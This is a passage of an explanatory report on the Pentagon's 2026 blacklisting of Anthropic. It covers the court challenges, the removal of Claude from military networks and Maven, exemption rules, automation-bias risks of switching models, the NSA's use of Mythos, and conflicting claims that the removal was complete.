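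The refusal on 8 April probably mattered more to contractors than to the Pentagon's own staff. The department could have switched off Claude on its own networks without any designation. But telling hundreds of companies to remove it from their work is easier with a formal finding, because their contracts already require them to obey one. By July the Pentagon was relying on the second designation to do this.

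Lin's final ruling came too late to affect Maven, the most important system, which by Michael's account had stopped using Claude months before. The Pentagon-wide deadline of 29 September was only 33 days away, and the D.C. Circuit ruled four days before the deadline. If Anthropic had won there, contractors that had not finished replacing Claude could have asked whether they still needed to, but most of the engineering was probably complete.

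The litigation may also have affected the removal, because it gave the Pentagon a reason to stop discussing a settlement, the one thing likely to have kept Claude on the classified networks. In May Michael said that talks with Anthropic were on hold because of its legal challenge. The lawsuits also made public Michael's memorandum, the emails with Amodei and the government's concession about hidden access. Otherwise, outsiders would have had little more than social media posts and anonymous briefings to judge the ban by.

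### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the D.C. Circuit's full bench ("en banc"). It argued that the case raised questions of exceptional importance and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling and with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's main complaint about the statute, that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

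The D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most requests for a rehearing. But a divided panel, a new reading of a little-used law and a conflict with another federal court all make a rehearing more likely.

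If the full court agreed to rehear the case, Hegseth's designation of Anthropic would stay in force until it ruled, unless the judges suspended it, which they declined to do in April. If they refuse a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. An appeal from Lin's final ruling would go to the Ninth Circuit, so the Supreme Court may have to settle the constitutional disagreement. WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, expected years of appeals over both rulings.

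### What a victory would restore

If Anthropic won in the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon could no longer cite the second designation when telling contractors to remove Claude. A company such as Palantir could offer a product containing Claude for Pentagon work, and Anthropic could compete for contracts itself. A win would also remove an official finding that Anthropic endangers national security, which may matter to customers with no military ties.

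Overturning the designation would not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation, according to the Clearinghouse, and they would not automatically resume. Hegseth's January rule on "any lawful use" would still apply to new AI contracts, so Anthropic would face the same demand it refused in February. A new version of Claude would need testing and approval before it ran on a classified network, and engineers would have to fit it back into software they have since adapted to other models.

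The effect of a victory would also depend on its grounds. If the full court found only that Hegseth should have given notice earlier, he could give notice, hear Anthropic's response and issue the same designation again. If it ruled for Anthropic on free speech, he could still act for other reasons, but he would have to show that the company's criticism was not one of them. Henderson's reading of "manipulate" would protect Anthropic most, because the 2018 act would not cover an openly stated restriction, whatever procedure Hegseth followed. That reading would also protect OpenAI and Google. A supplier that refused a contract term could still lose the sale, but the Pentagon could not use the act to punish it for refusing.

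## Did military work continue, and is Claude gone?

Military work continued, mainly because the Pentagon kept using Claude while it installed other models. Claude was probably off the classified networks by early October 2026, when the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven the week before. The Air Force had also told its contractors over the summer that they could wait, and the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency, had kept using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos.

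### Working through the changeover

The phase-out let commanders keep Claude until they had a replacement. On 17 March, 18 days after Hegseth announced the ban, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products being used in operations against Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported both his estimate and the start of work to install other language models.

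If Stanley was right, the move could not have started before mid-April. The White House's count of more than 13,000 American strikes covers the first 38 days of the war, through 6 April. Most of the people planning those strikes could therefore probably still use Claude, though the Marines had given it up in Maven by 20 March. The power users tested rival models on a separate platform, so their tests did not interrupt work in Maven.

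Anthropic did not try to cut off the military's access to Claude. Amodei promised in March to keep supplying models during any transition, according to daily.dev's summary of his statement. The company couldn't switch off a copy of Claude it had already delivered, so the promise mattered mostly for technical help and new versions.

Work suffered more in offices that obeyed the order early. In Air Force Times' March report, an official said staff were searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, a job Claude had been doing. Programmers lost Claude Code, which several people said was widely used at the Pentagon, and developers faced losing the agents they had built to sift data. A second senior official acknowledged the frustration but said developers should not rely on a single tool. These complaints date from the first three weeks, when almost no alternatives were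 available for classified work.

A Pentagon technologist said some other staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were in the middle of building new workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the six months ran out. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

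Waiting was a reasonable gamble in March, since Michael had told Amodei on the 4th that the two sides were very close to a deal. It kept work going, but anyone who built a workflow on Claude that month had to rebuild it later.

The change went faster than some contractors expected. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. By the Pentagon's account, the whole removal took about seven months, and Maven took less, but Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, and Maven's platform stayed in place. Updates can be even faster. An anonymous official said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times article carried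 by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article does not name the network, and four days would be far more impressive on a Secret network than on GenAI.mil.

It is hard to judge whether operations got worse. Sankar said there was no operational impact, but he works for a supplier. The people who described lost productivity spoke anonymously and mostly liked Claude. The Pentagon has published no evidence that would settle the question, such as how long analysts took to produce a usable summary before and after the change.

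### Exemptions from the deadline

Davies's March memo allowed exemptions for some use of Claude to continue after the deadline, but only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Alper 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). She would consider them only for critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no workable substitute, and the unit asking had to submit a full plan for reducing the risk. Only Davies could approve an exemption, CBS News reported. The April memo that set the final deadline probably kept this rule, because Breaking Defense found the two texts almost identical.

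Every unit could use Claude without an exemption until the 29 September deadline, so Claude's continued use during the war's first months did not depend on exemptions.

That timing made the test much harder to pass. In March almost any user on a classified network could have argued that there was no alternative, because Claude was the only frontier model there. By September Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok. A unit that wanted to keep Claude for summarising reports would have had to explain why neither would do, and a preference for Claude's writing would hardly have counted. A unit that needed something only Anthropic's models could do would have had the strongest case.

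Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", mostly because contractors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. For instance, a company might be using open-source code without knowing that Anthropic had written it.

There is no public record of Davies granting an exemption, or of how many units requested one. That is weak evidence that none was granted, since the Pentagon would have good reason to keep an approval secret. Any approved request would identify a critical military task that depended on a banned supplier.

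The memo also required officials to first clear the systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, Alper reported. If the Pentagon really believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, this was the right order. But if any of those systems contained Claude, their operators would have the least time to test a replacement, and a mistake there could do the most damage. A unit in that position would have had good reason to ask for more time.

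### Changing models in the middle of a war

Lauren Kahn worried that analysts would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She told Scientific American that she expected "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias in the early stages".

Suppose Claude and its replacement each make a serious mistake in 50 out of 1,000 summaries. Analysts who know Claude's habits catch 40 of its mistakes and miss 10. With the new model, they look in some of the wrong places and catch only 25, so the number they miss rises from 10 to 25 even though the two models are equally accurate. If analysts still caught only half the mistakes, the replacement would have to make just 20, or 60% fewer than Claude, to bring the number missed back to 10. A test that scored only the models would rate them equal and wouldn't detect the increase in missed mistakes.

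The numbers are invented, and the effect could also be the opposite. Some analysts distrust an unfamiliar tool and check everything it writes, which takes longer but catches more errors. The danger is greater if users take to the new model quickly, as Michael said Maven's users did with ChatGPT, because people may be less careful about checking a tool they like.

Wartime gives people less time to check a model's output. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military could potentially turn around the next strike in under four hours. He stressed that a human was still involved. But that person shares those few hours with everyone else in the chain and has to read the model's summary, compare it with the original reports and make a decision, and the comparison is the easiest step to shorten.

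Some managers were pushing staff to use AI more. One official told Vincent in September that he would not look at any work his team had not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn a new skill. He was talking about the unclassified GenAI.mil, which he called imperfect. Forcing people to practise may well teach them a model's weaknesses sooner. But requiring staff to use AI without also requiring them to check its answers can teach them to treat running work through the model as a formality.

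All this supports Kahn's reasoning but doesn't measure the risk. Nobody has published a count of the errors analysts missed before and after the change, or linked a particular military mistake to it. The Pentagon could collect such figures by putting summaries with known errors into training exercises and recording how many the analysts caught with each model, but it would have needed to start before Claude disappeared.

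### The NSA and Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named. *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that the unnamed organisations included the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Two sources confirmed that the NSA was using the model, and one said that its use was spreading elsewhere in the Pentagon.

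Two days before that report, Amodei had met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Sources told Axios that the next steps would involve departments other than the Pentagon. The White House was apparently trying to benefit from Mythos without making Hegseth back down, but one of his agencies already had it.

The Financial Times reported that by June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to deploy Mythos. Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) repeated a claim that the agency was using the model for attacks. But Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) described offensive use as unconfirmed.

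The defensive work is better established, though one account of it has been disputed. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that Rudd had been describing a "red team" exercise, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported both versions. The correction mainly changes the circumstances of the break-ins, and it would still be alarming if Mythos got into that many systems during a controlled test.

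The NSA then lost some of its access for a reason unrelated to Hegseth's ban. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling them for every customer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report. On 19 June some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos, Defense One's sources said, though the agency might still have access to earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official who corrected Warner said the red teams had lost access too, because it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for security researchers. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

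In August officials said the Pentagon did not allow Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code but was still letting the NSA use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The agency was using them to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

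No public document explains how this fitted the ban. Davies may have granted an exemption, since the NSA's defensive work fits her conditions well. Protecting the Pentagon's own systems supports national security, and senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws there would be far harder without Mythos. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have reasoned that the designation was not meant to stop purchases like an early-access trial. The word "experimental" is consistent with either explanation.

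The arrangement weakens the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic endangered its systems. The Pentagon saw a risk of sabotage in Claude Gov, even though Anthropic's staff had no access to it after delivering it. Yet the Financial Times reported that Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA on a model that could break into secret networks. The NSA is unlikely to have invited them in if it feared sabotage.

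The Pentagon can answer that a red team that has to stop using Mythos halfway through an exercise loses a day's work, but a commander who loses an intelligence tool during a battle may lose much more. Michael's complaint was partly that Anthropic might refuse to support an operation, and that risk matters much less for an experiment than for a war plan. This answer is reasonable about reliability, but it doesn't address the claim that the company might tamper with its products.

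Nothing made public by early December establishes whether the NSA still uses Mythos. In October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, which would include the NSA if officials meant it literally. But officials had been just as firm in August, when one called the mandate to remove Anthropic absolute even though the NSA was using Mythos with permission.

### Conflicting claims of completion

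| Date in 2026 | Who made the claim | How much had moved | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | The department, on X | At least two-thirds of AI workflows | Not mentioned |
| August | Anonymous officials, to The New York Times | Close to 100% of military systems that had used Claude's government version | All use of Anthropic's tools had ended |
| 10 September | Michael, to reporters | About 90% | Moved "months ago" |
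| 5 October | The BBC | The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products | Sources placed Claude there the week before |

On 14 June Hegseth posted that the department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever" three months earlier, according to Fortune (2026). But around the same time the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, so as much as a third still ran on Anthropic's models.

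The August and September figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing, since the share should not fall from nearly 100% to 90%, but they may well measure different things. The August officials were counting systems that had used Claude. Michael was describing the move on the classified side and did not say what his percentage counted. If 19 out of 20 systems had moved but the last one handled a tenth of the work, both 95% and 90% would be accurate. Michael introduced his figure with "I'd say", so he may also have been estimating. His figure is still the better one to use, because he gave it on the record and it was less flattering to the Pentagon.

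His timetable was ambitious. If the June and September percentages are comparable, the Pentagon moved about 23% of the work in the 87 days between them. At that pace, the last 10% would have taken 37 more days, until about 17 October. To finish by the end of September, the Pentagon had to work nearly twice as fast. That is possible, since deadlines make people work faster and staff often leave deletion until last, but the hardest systems also tend to come last. 정 attributed the late finish to Claude being in so many systems.

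The claims about Maven conflict more seriously. Michael and the August officials both said Maven's work had already moved, but if the BBC's sources were right, someone could still reach Claude through Maven around the 29 September deadline.

One possible explanation is that Palantir switched Maven's main workflows to ChatGPT and Grok during the spring or summer but left Claude on the network for a few users, or as a fallback. Michael's statement that the work had "transitioned" and the BBC's report would then both be true, but the August statement that the Pentagon had ceased "all use" of Anthropic's tools in Maven would still be too strong. The officials may have been describing the version of Maven they knew best, since the software runs in many commands. Or the BBC's sources may have been mistaken, or have seen Claude's name in a menu after it stopped working.

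The first explanation fits the most evidence. It also fits the cautious practice of keeping an old model available until its replacement has been shown to work. If this explanation is correct, Maven depended on Claude for a few months after the ban and kept some access to it until about the deadline.

### What "stopped using" leaves out

The BBC's report concerned the Pentagon's own use of Claude, not its contractors' use. The March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify companies, which then had to certify by the deadline that they had fully complied. In July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September or put their Pentagon business at risk. Within a month it told them they were "not required to remove" the products "at this time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It added that the guidance might change again, depending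 on the litigation.

The 1 September date therefore no longer applied to those companies. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary. Judge Lin was about to rule and the D.C. Circuit was still deliberating, so the Air Force may have wanted to avoid forcing companies into expensive work that a court might soon make unnecessary. The New York Times saw a deeper problem, which was that Hegseth wanted to avoid hurting the military while punishing a company whose products were used throughout the defence industry.

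The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling removed the Air Force's most obvious reason to wait, but another remains because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). There is no public sign that the Air Force has renewed its order. Some of its contractors may therefore still have Anthropic's products, with its permission, in systems that connect to its networks.

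Few contractors have discussed this. Lockheed Martin declined to comment directly on the Air Force's letter but said it expected "minimal impacts" because it does not rely on a single language model for any part of its work. A smaller software company that had built its product around Claude might have expected much larger ones.

Exemptions are the second gap. A unit with Davies's permission could have kept using Claude after 29 September, and officials might still have called the replacement finished, because an approved exception does not break the rule. The same is true of the NSA's experiments with Mythos.

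The date on which access ended is also missing. Michael's forecast on 10 September and the BBC's report on 5 October put the end of most remaining use between those dates, and the BBC's sources suggest that use in Maven ended in the last week or so of that period. But the Pentagon has not said when it blocked the last request to Claude or when it deleted the last copy. These dates may be months apart, because a copy that nobody can use may stay on a server.

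Officials have left Anthropic little hope of coming back. When a New York Times reporter asked Michael in May whether the company could do anything to regain favour, he replied, "Not at the Department of War".
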